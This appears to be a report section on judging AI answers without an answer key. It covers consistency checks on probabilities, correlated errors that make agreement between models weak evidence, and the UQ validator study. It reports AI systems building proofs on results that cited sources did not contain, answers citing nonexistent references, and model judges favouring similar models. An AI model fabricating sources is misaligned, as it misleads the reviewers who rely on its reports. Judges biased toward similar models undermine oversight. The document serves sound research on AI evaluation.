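Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found logical contradictions in AI decisions in three areas where the right decision is hard to establish: chess positions, forecasts and legal judgements. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers had added a crime to the defendant's record.

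People can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent even when they can't check its answers. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%, and "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone. Suppose a model gives a conjecture a 90% chance of being true and gives its negation 30%. These add up to 120%, so at least one of them is wrong, although nobody knows which.

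Researchers can measure part of a model's calibration error exactly by asking for its confidence in many statements and in their negations. One statement in each pair is true, so half of all the statements are true, whatever the answers turn out to be. If the model's average confidence over all of them is 60%, it is overconfident by 10 points. This works even for questions that nobody will ever settle, provided that each statement is either true or false.

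A similar check compares confidence before and after further reasoning. If a model gives the same set of statements an average probability of 70% at first and 80% after thinking longer, it can't have been calibrated both times, because the share of true statements hasn't changed.

These consistency checks can show that a model's calibration error is at least a certain size, but they can't put an upper limit on it. A model that always gives 50% to a statement and 50% to its negation passes the first check, and so does one that gives 99% to the false statement in each pair and 1% to the true one. More checks would catch some of these models, but not one whose probabilities all follow from a consistent false theory.

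### Agreement between models

If several models independently reach the same answer, that seems to be good evidence for it. But models often make the same mistakes. Suppose that two models are each right with probability $a$, independently of each other, and that when both are wrong their answers match with probability $q$. If they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2 q}.$$

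| Questions | Accuracy of each model (%) | Matching answers when both are wrong (%) | Chance of being right when they agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 5 | 99 |
| Easy | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| Hard | 30 | 5 | 79 |
| Hard | 30 | 60 | 23 |

When wrong answers rarely match, agreement between models is useful evidence that an answer is correct, even on hard questions. When wrong answers match 60% of the time, the answers that models agree on are 90% accurate on the easy questions but 23% accurate on the hard ones, below the 30% accuracy of one model alone. Someone who used the easy questions to set their confidence in agreed answers would be overconfident by 67 percentage points on the hard ones.

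A 60% chance that two models give the same answer when both are wrong is realistic for at least some tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that rate on one leaderboard. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

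Tan and colleagues' results on consistent errors showed that the overlap isn't always so large. But the value of $q$ matters a great deal, and nobody can measure it on questions without known answers.

Two of the four systems made the same kind of error on a probability problem in the second batch of First Proof. They built their proofs on very similar pairs of intermediate results, which they attributed to published work. The referees found that the cited sources didn't contain these results, and Abouzaid and colleagues rejected both proofs. Both systems used GPT-5.5 Pro, so their agreement was hardly independent support for those results.

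### Unsolved questions from the internet

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to evaluate models on questions that nobody had answered. They selected 500 questions, on subjects from mathematics to science fiction, from about 3 million unanswered ones on the Stack Exchange websites. They then built validators, which use one or more models to judge an answer without an answer key.

The validators were tested on 500 answers to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. About 13% of the answers were right. Among answers that all five models in a group approved, 25% were right, only slightly more than the 22% for answers approved by a single model, o3, using the same kind of check. The best combination raised this to 40%, but it approved only about a quarter of the right answers.

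A validator that had o3 check each answer in several ways over three rounds did somewhat worse, at 31%. When the researchers applied a three-round validator of this design to the unsolved questions, answers to 144 of them passed. By the time the paper appeared, people had checked answers to 91 of these questions and found correct ones for only ten (11%). Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist.

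The drop from 31% to 11% could have happened even if the validator was as good at its job as before. If it approved right and wrong answers at the same rates, but only 4% of all the answers were right instead of 13%, the share of approved answers that were right would fall to 11%. A confidence of 31%, correctly measured on the exam, would still have been almost three times too high on the unsolved questions. It took human reviewers to find this out, and they could judge only some of the answers.

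The project also produced numerical estimates that could have served as a delayed test of calibration. While selecting questions, Nie and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each one and a second model estimate, from 0% to 100%, the chance that the attempt was correct. They used the estimates only to discard questions that seemed too easy, keeping those with an average estimate of 40% or less. If the estimates still exist, researchers could compare them with whether the attempts turn out to be correct as people answer the questions. They would also need the discarded questions, because the ones that were kept can test only low-confidence estimates.
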